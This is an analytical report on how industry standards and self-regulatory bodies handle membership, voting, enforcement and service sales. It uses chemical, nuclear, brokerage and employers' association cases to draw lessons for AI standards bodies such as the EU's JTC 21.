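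A balance rule might not have saved the plastic proposal. The recruits made up about 29 per cent of the voters, so they could have swung the result without giving the steel industry a majority. Balance rules also depend on who assigns members to categories. An AI company that sells models and also uses other companies' models could count as a producer or a user, and a charity that depends on that company's grants might count as independent.

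Another safeguard is to require more than a simple majority. ISO needs two-thirds of its participating national members to approve a draft. OASIS, a consortium that writes software standards, requires that two-thirds of its members approve and no more than a quarter object. These rules make a standard harder to force through but easier to block. The steel group would have needed only 32 recruits to stop the plastic proposal at the 1980 meeting if approval had required a two-thirds vote.

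Who casts the votes can matter more than the size of the majority. ISO's members are national bodies, so a company that packed one country's committee would gain at most one vote. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, a committee chair judges whether there is "rough consensus" rather than relying on a count, and a separate steering group reviews the decision and hears appeals. Recruiting 230 silent supporters would achieve little there, though a persistent minority can still delay the work.

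A waiting period before new members can vote would also make it harder to pack an AI standards body at the last minute. None of these rules prevents the less visible advantage that Leiponen found, because companies can still agree on a text before the formal process begins.

### Why bodies still need interested companies

A standards body could avoid some of these problems by excluding companies that have a stake in the result, but it would lose much of its expertise. In his dissent in the Allied Tube case, Justice White wrote that governments rely on such bodies because the people who design, make and sell a product understand it best. He feared that the threat of lawsuits would discourage these people from raising honest safety concerns.

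The argument for including large developers is stronger for frontier AI than for electrical tubing. Any competent laboratory can burn a piece of plastic and measure the fumes, but an outsider may have no access to an unreleased model or to records of how it failed in testing. Large developers can also afford to lend specialists to a committee for months. A standards body that excluded them might lack the information and expertise to write a test that works.

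Leiponen draws on earlier research suggesting that companies often don't know which technical solution would suit them, and care more about finding one that works than about whose version wins. The many 3GPP members who came to learn benefited from having the leading companies there.

However, a company can supply expertise without controlling the decision. The majority in the Allied Tube case distinguished between persuading an independent decision-maker and having the power to decide. An AI body could let developers present evidence and draft tests, then leave approval to a group in which they are a minority. Developers might all prefer a test that is easy to pass, in which case the danger would be easy agreement rather than deadlock. The group's neutral members would therefore need enough technical help to recognise a weak test.

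### Europe's AI standards committee

JTC 21, the joint AI committee that the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, is a current example of a large, mixed committee. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the Commission cites one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. They can show compliance in other ways, but this is usually harder, so they have less reason to turn to another standards body.

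More than 1,000 experts contribute to the work through five working groups and national standards bodies, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). A committee presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) says they come from organisations in more than 20 countries, including large and small businesses, researchers, consumer groups and other non-governmental organisations. Staff from the Commission's AI Office also take part and assess whether the drafts meet the Commission's request.

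The presentation does not break down participation by type of organisation. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that industry's involvement in setting standards under the EU AI Act could weaken the constraints on AI agents. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) reports a concern that the standards may favour large companies over citizens and small firms.

Cost is a barrier for small firms and civil society groups. Farrell and Simcoe cite a 2002 estimate that a medium to large company spends $50,000 a year on salaries, travel and fees for each standards body it takes part in. That is a tiny expense for Google, but a start-up or charity might have to employ one fewer person to pay for it. Reading the finished standards can also cost money, because standards organisations charge for copies to fund their work. The European Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest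 in free access to standards that support EU law, but ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission have brought a related legal challenge.

Newcomers may also arrive after others have settled much of the text. JTC 21 can adopt standards directly from an international committee, run by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, that has worked on AI since 2018. A small European firm that joins JTC 21 may therefore discuss a document that larger companies negotiated elsewhere, much like the small firms outside the mobile phone clubs.

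CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 has tried to widen participation through its Task Group Inclusiveness, which runs workshops and surveys. The group's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) had reached its twelfth edition by December 2025. Charities can learn about the committee from the newsletter, but they still need money to pay someone to attend for three years.

### How much of Europe's delay comes from membership?

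The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later moved to August 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted a standard on quality management, EN 18286, on July 12, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Estonian standards organisation EVS, in *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), calls it the first of its kind. After EN 18286 appeared, a list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still showed the standards on risk management and trustworthiness as under development.

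Membership explains some of this delay. The committee told the Council that including different views and reaching consensus takes time, and that many of its experts had never drafted a standard before. A body can train newcomers, but training won't settle a disagreement between a company and a consumer group.

The committee also blamed the technical complexity of the work, which would have slowed any committee, whatever its membership. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, adds that the Commission asked for standards in areas where nobody had yet established good practice. He also notes that other European standards have been late. The revision of one cement standard has taken more than a decade, although cement makers presumably differ far less from one another than the members of JTC 21 do.

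None of these accounts measures how much each cause contributed. As a rough comparison, Simcoe found that growth in commercial participation at the Internet Engineering Task Force added the equivalent of about 30 per cent of the average time for a standard. Even if membership had a similar effect in Europe, other causes would account for most of the time taken. JTC 21 also had a broad membership from early on, so it can't be compared with an earlier, narrower version of the committee.

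The delay may have benefited companies that wanted more time before the law applied to them. The law firm CMS reported that slow progress on the standards had led to suggestions to postpone parts of the Act. In June 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Some members therefore had little to lose from slow drafting, though this does not show that any company stalled the committee on purpose.

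In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up standards development by narrowing the group that writes the text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups would then give final comments on the drafts before a public consultation. CMS reports that several committee members warned that the plan could undermine consensus.

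It is hard to tell whether the smaller group worked. CEN-CENELEC did not name the six drafts, and EN 18286 was already nearly ready for consultation when the group began, so its adoption is weak evidence either way. The change favours organisations that could already afford to send active experts. If the consultation on a draft is positive, CEN and CENELEC will also skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. A small firm that finds a problem at that stage may have to work with the first version until the committee revises it.

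## When have industry bodies enforced rules on their members?

The AI bodies are young, so the longer enforcement records of other industries are useful, and three American examples differ widely. Chemical manufacturers wrote a detailed safety code, but their association expelled nobody for ignoring it in the code's first decade. Operators of nuclear power plants let their own institute inspect them while a government regulator watched. Stockbrokers must by law belong to FINRA, which can put them out of business.

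| | Responsible Care (chemicals) | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | FINRA (brokers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Every member of the trade association, which companies join by choice | No law requires it, but all US operators belong | Most firms that trade securities for the public, by law |
| How alike the members are | Same industry, very different sizes | Few, and all in the same business | Thousands of firms, from tiny brokers to Wall Street banks |
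| Who inspects | Members assessed themselves until outside certification began in 2005 | The Institute's staff and people from other operators | FINRA's own examiners |
| Sanction | Expulsion in theory | Poor ratings, dearer insurance, a report to the regulator | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
| What stands behind it | Public opinion and the threat of new laws | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a mutual insurer | Federal law and the SEC |

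### A chemical safety code without sanctions

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care in 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands and damaged the whole industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so every company had a reason to want the others to behave responsibly.

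The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not require specific results. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to remove any member that persistently broke the codes, but it had not removed anyone.

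King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. They then compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry.

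Large companies, well-known companies and those that specialised in chemicals were more likely to take part. Olson's theory would predict this, because these companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But companies that polluted more than their peers and companies in dirtier branches of the industry were also more likely to take part.

Economists call this adverse selection, which here means that a programme attracts the companies most likely to damage it. Suppose membership is worth $2 million a year to a clean company and $5 million to a dirty one, which has more criticism to deflect. Complying would cost the clean company $1 million and the dirty one $8 million. If nobody checks, the dirty company joins, changes nothing and gains $5 million. If the association inspects its members and expels those that don't comply, the dirty company stays out, because complying would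 cost it $3 million more than membership is worth.

Expulsion protects the association's name, but the expelled company carries on polluting. A body that wants to make a whole industry safer also needs a way to influence the companies it expels.

King and Lenox's results do not prove that companies joined to hide a poor record. A company's branch of the industry predicted membership more strongly than how clean the company was compared with others in that branch. Makers of the most dangerous chemicals may have joined because they had the most to fear from another Bhopal. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. There was also no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

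### Did members pollute less?

Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the study period, but members did not lead the improvement. King and Lenox estimate that after 1990 non-members' yearly rate of improvement was about 11 percentage points higher than in the late 1980s, while members' rate rose by less than two points.

When the researchers measured each company against others in its branch, members again improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant when they compared each company only with its own record, a test that depends on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Responsible Care probably did not speed up its members' progress, but the evidence that it slowed them down is weaker.

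The code could have slowed members down by working like insurance. After an accident, a member could defend itself by saying it had followed a code the whole industry accepted. A company with that protection has less reason to take care, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Companies choose whether to join, so members and non-members may differ in ways that affect pollution whether or not the programme works. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, and joining would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly change how much the Louisiana plant pollutes, so a change in Louisiana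 is more likely to come from the programme. The method would mislead if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset about four years of cuts. An earlier draft, with a slightly smaller sample, found no reduction on average and increases of 7 to 9 per cent in several of its tests. The size of the effect depends on the data and the method, but neither version found that members polluted less on average.

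The results for accidents were different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 per cent. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. Even this reduction contributed to estimated savings of $180 million a year.

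The findings on pollution and accidents are compatible. An explosion can wreck a company's own plant and injure its own workers, so managers may have welcomed advice on how to prevent one. A company's everyday emissions do it much less harm. If that explains the difference, a code without sanctions can help members that don't know how to reduce a risk, but does little if they have no reason to act. An AI body might likewise be good at sharing ways for developers to protect their own systems but bad at persuading them to delay a product.

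All these studies relied on emissions and accident records that covered companies inside and outside the programme. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. To repeat it for AI, researchers would need comparable safety records from developers inside and outside a standards body.

### What outside certification changed

The association announced in 2002 that outside auditors would have to certify every member. It launched the system in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Andrew King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited research he did with Lenox for helping to bring about reform. King adds that the association designed a system for disciplining companies that did not comply, and that more recent research seemed to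 show that the changes were having a positive effect.

Two later studies found no such effect from certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members among 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, before and after certification became compulsory, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on their likelihood or severity.

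Both studies could have missed a modest improvement. But the auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, which a company can have without reaching any particular level of emissions. The AI companies that promised at the White House to hire external auditors could have the same problem if the auditors look only at internal controls.

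### Why chemical distributors expelled members

Responsible Care did change how manufacturers dealt with the companies that transported and distributed their chemicals. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes interviews at 16 mid-sized chemical firms in 1995. Some firms said the programme had made little difference to them, others used it mainly for publicity, and a few had put significant resources into it. But all 16 had begun to audit the safety practices of their carriers and demanded much more of their distributors than before.

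Those distributors were more willing than the manufacturers to punish one another. The National Association of Chemical Distributors introduced its own code in 1991 and suspended several members that missed the first self-assessment deadline. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused an outside review of their written policies. In 1998 it voted to make on-site audits compulsory, and it expelled nine more companies for refusing them.

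By contrast, the manufacturers' association preferred persuasion. In 1996 its board decided to give the names of lagging members to a committee, which urged those members to do more. Some reportedly resigned under this pressure. In 2000 the board agreed to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and show them the ranking, but the association still said it had not expelled anyone.

Distributors had a commercial reason to be strict. Their contracts let manufacturers audit them freely, so a distributor with ten manufacturers could face ten different audits. A single audit that every manufacturer accepted would be cheaper, which encouraged distributors to support one. Nash calls the arrangement "lead industry regulation", because large companies in one industry set the rules for the smaller firms that trade with them. A manufacturer loses little by dropping a careless distributor, unlike an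 association that expels a large member.

The distributors' association ended the memberships of companies that refused an audit, but kept those companies' names secret. Expelling a company for refusing an audit is easier than judging that it has failed one. By April 2000, auditors had visited more than 120 companies and required only three to have a second audit. That could mean distributors handled chemicals well or the audit was easy to pass. When Nash wrote, researchers had not yet tested whether the code reduced harm.

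### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

Nuclear operators had a stronger shared interest in safety than chemical companies did, because after Three Mile Island, another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by Joseph Rees, describes the industry's response.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations staffs its inspection teams partly with people from other operators, who know how a well-run plant should work. It rates each plant and shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives but not the public. An executive with a badly rated plant therefore has to face peers who could suffer from an accident there. A bad inspection can also raise the operator's insurance premiums.

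Rees judged the Institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, according to King and Lenox. King and Lenox point out several differences from Responsible Care. The Institute had far fewer members, and government regulation limited economic competition among them. It also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that oversees nuclear plants, as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

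The Institute has rarely carried out that threat. King and Lenox reported in 2000 that it had twice revealed its own assessment of a plant to the Commission. The Commission then did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Two reports may have been enough to show every operator that ignoring the Institute could bring in the government. The arrangement gave the Institute a sanction that the Commission would impose, so members did not have to vote to punish one of their own.

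Limited competition probably helped too. Many operators were electricity companies with local monopolies, so they could tell other operators how to prevent a pump failure without losing customers. An AI developer may help a direct competitor by sharing a safety technique, or lose business to one by delaying a release.

The Institute's success is harder to test than Responsible Care's failure to cut pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when almost every company in an industry joins a programme at the same time, its effect is difficult to identify because there are no similar companies outside it to compare with members. The Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so plants might have become safer without the Institute.

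### FINRA's power to expel

FINRA has by far the most varied membership of the three bodies, with more than 3,000 firms ranging from brokers with a few employees to the largest Wall Street banks. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) describes FINRA as a private corporation registered with the SEC under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934.

FINRA handles differences in member size partly by reserving board seats for firms of each size. Firms with up to 150 registered brokers elect three directors, firms with 500 or more elect three, and those in between elect one. Neither the numerous small firms nor the largest banks can therefore win all of these seats. The board also has seats for particular parts of the industry, but directors from outside the industry outnumber those from inside it. The Agentic AI Foundation, by comparison, gives its gold members only one board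 seat between them.

Compulsory membership makes expulsion much more serious. A chemical company that left its association could still sell chemicals, but a broker that FINRA expels generally cannot do securities business with the public. A firm also can't escape a rule by resigning unless it gives up that business. FINRA can also fine or suspend a firm, which lets it punish a large member without losing it.

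Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, has tested the limits of this power. According to Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities*, the dispute involved about $54 million in securities that Alpine moved from 545 customer accounts it had declared "abandoned" into accounts it controlled.

In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine's expulsion and also ordered it to stop breaking the rules. Alpine's appeal within FINRA automatically put the expulsion on hold but left the second order in force. Alpine also sued, arguing that FINRA's powers were unconstitutional. FINRA then concluded that Alpine had violated the second order and used a faster procedure to expel it. According to the legal blog Notice & Comment, an expulsion under that procedure took effect immediately, before the SEC could review it.

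On November 22, 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington blocked the fast expulsion. Stradley's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains that FINRA could not expel Alpine this way until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had run out. The court relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, which National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024) summarises as a general requirement that a government body supervise any private organisation that a law gives a regulatory role. The three judges agreed on the narrow ruling, but Sidley notes that they split two to one on FINRA's broader authority.

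FINRA has kept its powers so far. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal, and the constitutional questions went back to a district court, which later dismissed Alpine's challenge. Alpine's lawyer had not filed a notice of appeal when AltsWire published *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. The article also reports that FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC reviews an expedited expulsion before it takes effect.

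The case shows that legal backing can also limit an industry body's power to expel members. Because the law makes FINRA membership compulsory, a government agency must be able to review an expulsion before it destroys a firm's business. A voluntary AI body could probably expel a member without waiting for an agency, but the member could keep selling its models.

FINRA's powers do not show that it protects investors well. Most brokers have to belong, so researchers cannot compare members with a similar group of non-members, which is the same problem they face with the nuclear institute.

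### Separating membership from sanctions and state backing

The three main cases differ in membership, sanctions and government involvement, so comparing them cannot show which of these matters most, but it can rule out some simple explanations.

Members of Responsible Care were in the same business and shared a reputation, but they did not cut their emissions faster than other companies. This is evidence that a common business and a shared reputation are not enough to make members comply. The industry also had dominant firms with a strong interest in its reputation. Nash notes that the chemical, oil and forestry industries, which all adopted environmental codes, tended to have a few very large firms that could afford to develop one. The presence of large members may therefore do more to explain why a code exists than whether members follow it.

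The mix of members may still affect compliance. Responsible Care's members varied greatly in size and in how much they polluted, and about nine in ten chemical companies in King and Lenox's sample did not join. Ten companies of equal size might have complied better with the same weak rules.

FINRA shows that a body can discipline members of very different sizes, at least when the law stops them from leaving. Its record does not show whether a voluntary body could do the same with such a varied membership. The nuclear institute could not close a plant itself, so a body does not need every power if it can call on someone who has it. But the institute's members were few, similar and largely protected from competition, and any of these conditions might have been essential to its success.

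Powerful suppliers made it possible for the chemical distributors to end memberships without government backing. Every body that put real pressure on its members had outsiders who made it hard to refuse, whether suppliers, the nuclear regulator and insurer, or the SEC and the law behind it. Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care, suggests that most companies may comply voluntarily only if someone can force the minority of free riders to comply too.

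The certification studies come closest to isolating the effect of a single change. Responsible Care, a programme for chemical manufacturers, replaced self-assessment with outside audits but remained voluntary. Neither emissions nor accidents changed measurably. Independent inspection therefore seems unlikely to be enough when inspectors check only management systems and companies can still leave.

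None of these cases involves a body with a few similar, fiercely competitive members and no outside authority behind it, which is roughly what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. The nuclear operators are the closest match in number and similarity, but they had a regulator and little competition. The three AI companies would also face a legal obstacle that FINRA largely avoids through government supervision. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often restrict the penalties competitors can impose on one another, so two of the companies might need legal permission to punish the third.

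## Why do associations turn to selling services, and what does that do to their rules?

An association that cannot punish its members still has to persuade them to pay dues every year. A safety norm gives companies little reason to pay, because they can benefit from it without joining. Many associations therefore also offer services, and some earn much of their income by selling them.

Most of the evidence comes from employers' associations, which companies formed to deal with trade unions and employment law. Many used to negotiate industry-wide agreements on pay and hours for their members to follow. When companies lost interest in these agreements, the associations needed another way to keep members.

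### From free benefits to paid services

An industry-wide pay agreement was a collective good for employers because it prevented a union from striking at one factory after another while its members elsewhere kept working and paid into the strike fund. But companies could often benefit from the agreement without paying dues to the employers' association. *Membership, Identity and Internal Organization in an Employers' Association* (Paoletti, Sheldon and Nacamulli, 2011) notes that Italian law applies such agreements to non-members too, which leaves the associations open to free riding.

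Associations responded by adding selective goods, which only members receive. *When territory matters* (Sheldon, Della Torre and Nacamulli, 2019) lists standardised services such as a telephone helpline on employment law, research on the labour market and seminars on workplace safety. Associations often develop these services from their collective work, since staff who have negotiated an agreement can also explain how to apply it.

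Associations sell elective goods to members and non-members, usually with a discount for members. An AI body would be selling an elective good if it charged a company for a team to test that company's model. If it sent every member the same guide to reporting incidents, the guide would be a selective good.

Services covered by dues and services sold for a fee can be stages of the same piece of work. At Assolombarda, the employers' association for the Milan area, a member with a financial problem can see a specialist, who may also help it negotiate with a bank. The member's dues cover both. If the company needs a loan guarantee or help with a merger, the specialist refers it to an affiliated organisation that charges a fee. Paoletti and colleagues warn that members may worry when an association starts charging for services that their dues used to cover.

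Sheldon and Thornthwaite (2004) explain in *Business or Association?* why Australian employers' associations came under pressure to sell services. As companies began to negotiate pay separately, they felt less of a common identity and valued collective goods less. They also needed more individual help, which cost more to provide. Large companies, which supplied much of the associations' money, used their own staff for this work. The associations risked keeping only small members that depended heavily on them.

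Small members cannot easily replace the dues of a large one. Suppose an association charges each company $1,000 plus $10 per employee. A company with 10,000 employees pays $101,000, while one with ten employees pays $1,100. If the large company leaves, the association needs 92 of the small ones to replace its dues, and it may have to answer helpline calls from all of them.

Large members do sometimes leave their associations. In 2011 the car maker Fiat signed its own labour contract with the unions and announced that it would quit Federmeccanica, the association for Italian engineering companies. According to Paoletti and colleagues, buying a majority of Chrysler had given Fiat more bargaining power, because it could now move production abroad more easily. Federmeccanica had to stay on good terms with the unions for the sake of its many smaller members.

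### Why a varied membership wants services

Members that cannot agree on a rule can still buy services individually. Suppose an AI body includes a frontier developer, a hospital and a small software company. They may never agree on whether a developer should delay a model until an outside auditor has checked it. But the hospital can buy staff training and the software company can buy legal advice without anyone else's consent. The body earns money from both without having to settle the disagreement.

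Differences in size have a similar effect, because small companies often lack specialists that large ones employ. *Employer association strategy in a decentralised employment relations system* (2004) examines the Australian Retailers' Association, which adapted well to the needs of small retailers but found it very difficult to stay relevant to large ones.

However, a varied membership does not always lead an association to sell services. Sheldon and Thornthwaite, as summarised by Paoletti and colleagues, identified five influences on this choice. Associations with plenty of spare money, or with members in the same area, were more likely to experiment with elective goods. Those that faced threats in the labour market, or promoted their leaders from within, were more likely to keep their original purpose. Associations that depended on small members faced pressure to provide more selective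 goods, and could not risk losing those members for an uncertain commercial gain.

Small members may lead an association to provide more services without selling many of them. An AI standards body with hundreds of start-ups might have to include testing tools and legal advice in its dues, because charging separately would drive the start-ups away.

A shared threat can also keep very different members interested in acting together. *The decline of Employers' Associations in the UK, 1976 to 2014*, by Gooberman, Hauptmeier and Heery (2019), describes how four Australian associations responded as bargaining moved to individual companies. Three were in sectors where unions had weakened and increasingly offered business services. The fourth still faced powerful unions and kept focusing on collective work.

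*Employer Association Responses to the Effects of Bargaining Decentralization* (Sheldon, Nacamulli and colleagues, 2016) compared eight employer associations, four in Australia and four in Italy. Those most affected by the move to company-level bargaining faced more competition and changed the most, in some cases by putting commercial aims first. This suggests that losing a common opponent, such as a powerful union, can push an association towards selling services even if its membership has not become more varied. For AI companies, the prospect of a strict new law might play the same role as a powerful union.

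### How services grew at Assolombarda

Assolombarda is the best-documented case of an association whose membership became more varied as its services grew. Paoletti and colleagues collected data there from 2004 to 2011, including 12 interviews, published accounts and internal documents. The association began in 1898 with 21 manufacturers and had about 5,800 members by the time of the study. Its dues depend partly on how many people a company employs, so its income from manufacturers fell quickly as Milan's factories closed or cut staff.

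In 2001 Assolombarda elected its first president who owned a small company. Senior staff wanted to keep a minimum size for members, but the president pushed successfully to abolish it. Many of the companies that joined afterwards had fewer than five workers, and some had only the owner. The association also changed its charter to admit service companies as well as manufacturers. One official recalled an earlier fear that recruiting service companies would "bastardize" the association's identity.

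By the end of 2009, service companies made up more than 41 per cent of the members. Companies with fewer than 15 employees made up more than half of the members but employed no more than a tenth of the workforce. Italy's strict rules on unfair dismissal did not apply to companies this small, so they had few labour disputes and needed little help resolving them. They mainly wanted customised services.

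Assolombarda began to treat its members more like customers. It built a database of more than 12,000 contacts inside member companies and ran regular satisfaction surveys. Every year, it sent the person who decided whether to renew a company's membership a report on the services the company had used.

Assolombarda also sold more services through Assoservizi, a firm it owns that provides outsourced accounting and personnel work, training and conferences. Assoservizi's revenue grew by about 60 per cent in four years to more than €11 million a year, about a quarter of the association's consolidated revenue. These sales added to dues rather than replacing them, since dues still brought in just over €32 million in 2009, roughly the average of the previous four years.

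Paoletti and colleagues conclude that the new members kept dues steady but weakened the association's common identity. They think Assolombarda was giving up its role in coordinating members and becoming a network through which companies found services. But they chose Assolombarda as an extreme case, and they also attribute the decline in common decisions to the move towards company-level bargaining. They did not measure whether members had become less likely to follow rules, so the case is better evidence of the shift to services than of its effect on compliance.

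Sheldon and colleagues later reached a more optimistic conclusion from studying the largest territorial associations in Italy (Assolombarda) and Australia. In addition to selling services, both had expanded their collective goods by promoting economic growth in their areas. An association that sells services can evidently also do work that benefits everyone. But members can support a campaign to attract investment to Milan without changing how they run their businesses, whereas a safety norm may require them to delay a product.

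### What replaced bargaining in Britain?

The number of British associations that negotiated with unions fell from 514 in 1976 to 97 in 2013–14, according to Gooberman and colleagues. Their count comes from a government list, and part of the early fall happened because officials removed trade associations that had never negotiated. ReWAGE's *A review of employer membership organisations in the UK* gives a figure of 48 for 2022.

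Some of the associations that disappeared from the list closed, while others merged or stopped bargaining and carried on with different work. Of the 160 removals for which reasons are available, 34 were mergers, but the records do not separate closures from changes of activity among the other 126. Gooberman and colleagues point out that no data follow individual associations from bargaining to other activities, so it isn't possible to calculate how many replaced an agreement with services.

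After its national agreement ended in 1989, the Engineering Employers' Federation turned to lobbying and to advising employers, including representing them at employment tribunals. These activities enabled it to survive, but its membership fell from 5,651 companies in 1980 to 2,302 in 2010–11.

In *Contemporary Employer Interest Representation in the United Kingdom*, Gooberman, Hauptmeier and Heery (2018) describe more broadly what such bodies do now. They identified 447 employers' organisations, collected data mainly from the organisations' websites, and conducted 68 interviews.

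| Activity | Share of the 447 organisations |
|---|---|
| Lobbying and other political work | 73% |
| Training | 69% |
| Code of conduct for members | 52% |
| Advice on employment law | 47% |
| Help with recruitment | 33% |
| Negotiating with unions, or advising on negotiations | 13% |

Among the British associations surveyed, services are now far more common than bargaining, but lobbying, a collective good, is the most common activity. Many of the services are selective goods. For example, associations often use dues to pay a commercial firm to run a legal helpline that members can call for free. The survey therefore shows that these associations provide many services, but not that they depend on selling them.

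Services have not entirely replaced rules, since 232 of the organisations had a code of conduct, often with disciplinary provisions. These codes mostly dealt with matters such as customer service and rarely covered employment. A code on a website also does not show that anyone enforces it.

*The evolution of employers' organisations in the United Kingdom* (Gooberman, Hauptmeier and Heery, 2019), which draws on 98 interviews, attributes the move into selling services mainly to outside pressures. Unions weakened, new laws gave individual workers more rights, and campaign groups demanded better treatment for carers, disabled people and others. Employers needed less help with strikes and more help with discrimination claims. Services may therefore have grown because members had new problems, rather than because a varied membership could no longer agree on rules.

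Some associations also loosened their rules to suit members. ReWAGE describes industries in which an employer can disregard the collective agreement and remain in the association as a "non-conforming" member, so the association continues to collect its dues.

### Are paying clients harder to discipline?

One view is that selling services weakens an association's rules because it turns members into clients. Paoletti and colleagues describe this change in how associations see their members, which is close to what Garaudel calls the service logic. An association that disciplines a member may lose that member's service fees as well as its dues. Staff may also find it awkward to investigate a company and then try to sell it training.

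Selling services may also change what members expect. A company that joins for cheap legal advice may accept less supervision than one that joins to support a common cause, and may see an inspection as poor customer service. Selling to non-members makes this worse, because a company that dislikes a rule can leave and still buy the service.

The opposite view is that a valuable service strengthens an association by giving it something to withhold. In Colombia, the government created a tax on coffee exports and let the national coffee federation spend the money on transport, marketing and better production. In Taiwan and Turkey, the governments let business associations distribute export quotas. A company that lost benefits like these could not buy them from a consultant.

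ReWAGE notes that some British associations may represent a member in a legal dispute only if the member has followed their advice on managing staff. An employer that ignored the recommended procedure for dismissing a worker would have to find its own lawyer. This puts pressure on a small company to comply, but much less on a large one with its own legal department.

Both views can be right, because services differ in how easily a member can replace them. For example, if dues are ignored, a developer will follow a safety norm that costs it $40,000 a year to avoid losing a service worth $100,000 a year that nobody else offers.

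Now suppose commercial firms sell the same service for $60,000, while the body charges members $50,000. An expelled developer would pay only $10,000 more for the service, so it would rather lose the discount than spend $40,000 on compliance. If supplying the service costs the body $35,000, the body would also lose $15,000 in profit by expelling the developer. Selling the service therefore gives the body little power over the developer and a financial reason not to expel it.

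Selling certificates could still give the body power over developers. If customers buy only certified models and no other organisation issues an acceptable certificate, a developer without one could lose contracts worth far more than the cost of compliance. The French cooperative of organic food retailers had similar power because its members were clients that could not easily find another supplier.

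A service that members cannot get elsewhere is therefore more useful for enforcement than one that is merely popular. Without government help, associations struggle to create such services, and most can offer little beyond directories, trade fairs, joint purchasing and insurance. If an association develops a customised service that sells well, private consultants are likely to copy it.

Even if a body's certificate has no substitute, the body may be lenient towards a developer that provides much of its fee income, just as associations hesitate to expel their largest members. The body could charge the same fee whether a model passes or fails, but it would still want the large developer to come back with its next model.

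### Badges that a body can take away

British employer forums, which encourage companies to treat particular groups of workers well, show how a body could use a badge to enforce standards. They mostly attract large companies. In data that Gooberman and colleagues collected from three forums, 70 per cent of members had more than 1,000 employees.

Sources differ on how firmly the forums enforce their standards. ReWAGE reports that such bodies typically make following their standards a condition of membership, and may require members to report on compliance or accept whistle-blowing procedures. *The evolution of employers' organisations in the United Kingdom* says members follow the forums' standards voluntarily, without fines or disciplinary measures.

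The two accounts may partly describe different organisations, since ReWAGE also covers accreditation schemes run by charities and other groups. They are also compatible if a body can withdraw a member's accreditation without fining it, which would take away a badge the company might use to impress customers and job applicants. Gooberman and colleagues wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet examined how consistently companies applied the forums' standards, so it is unclear how well this works.

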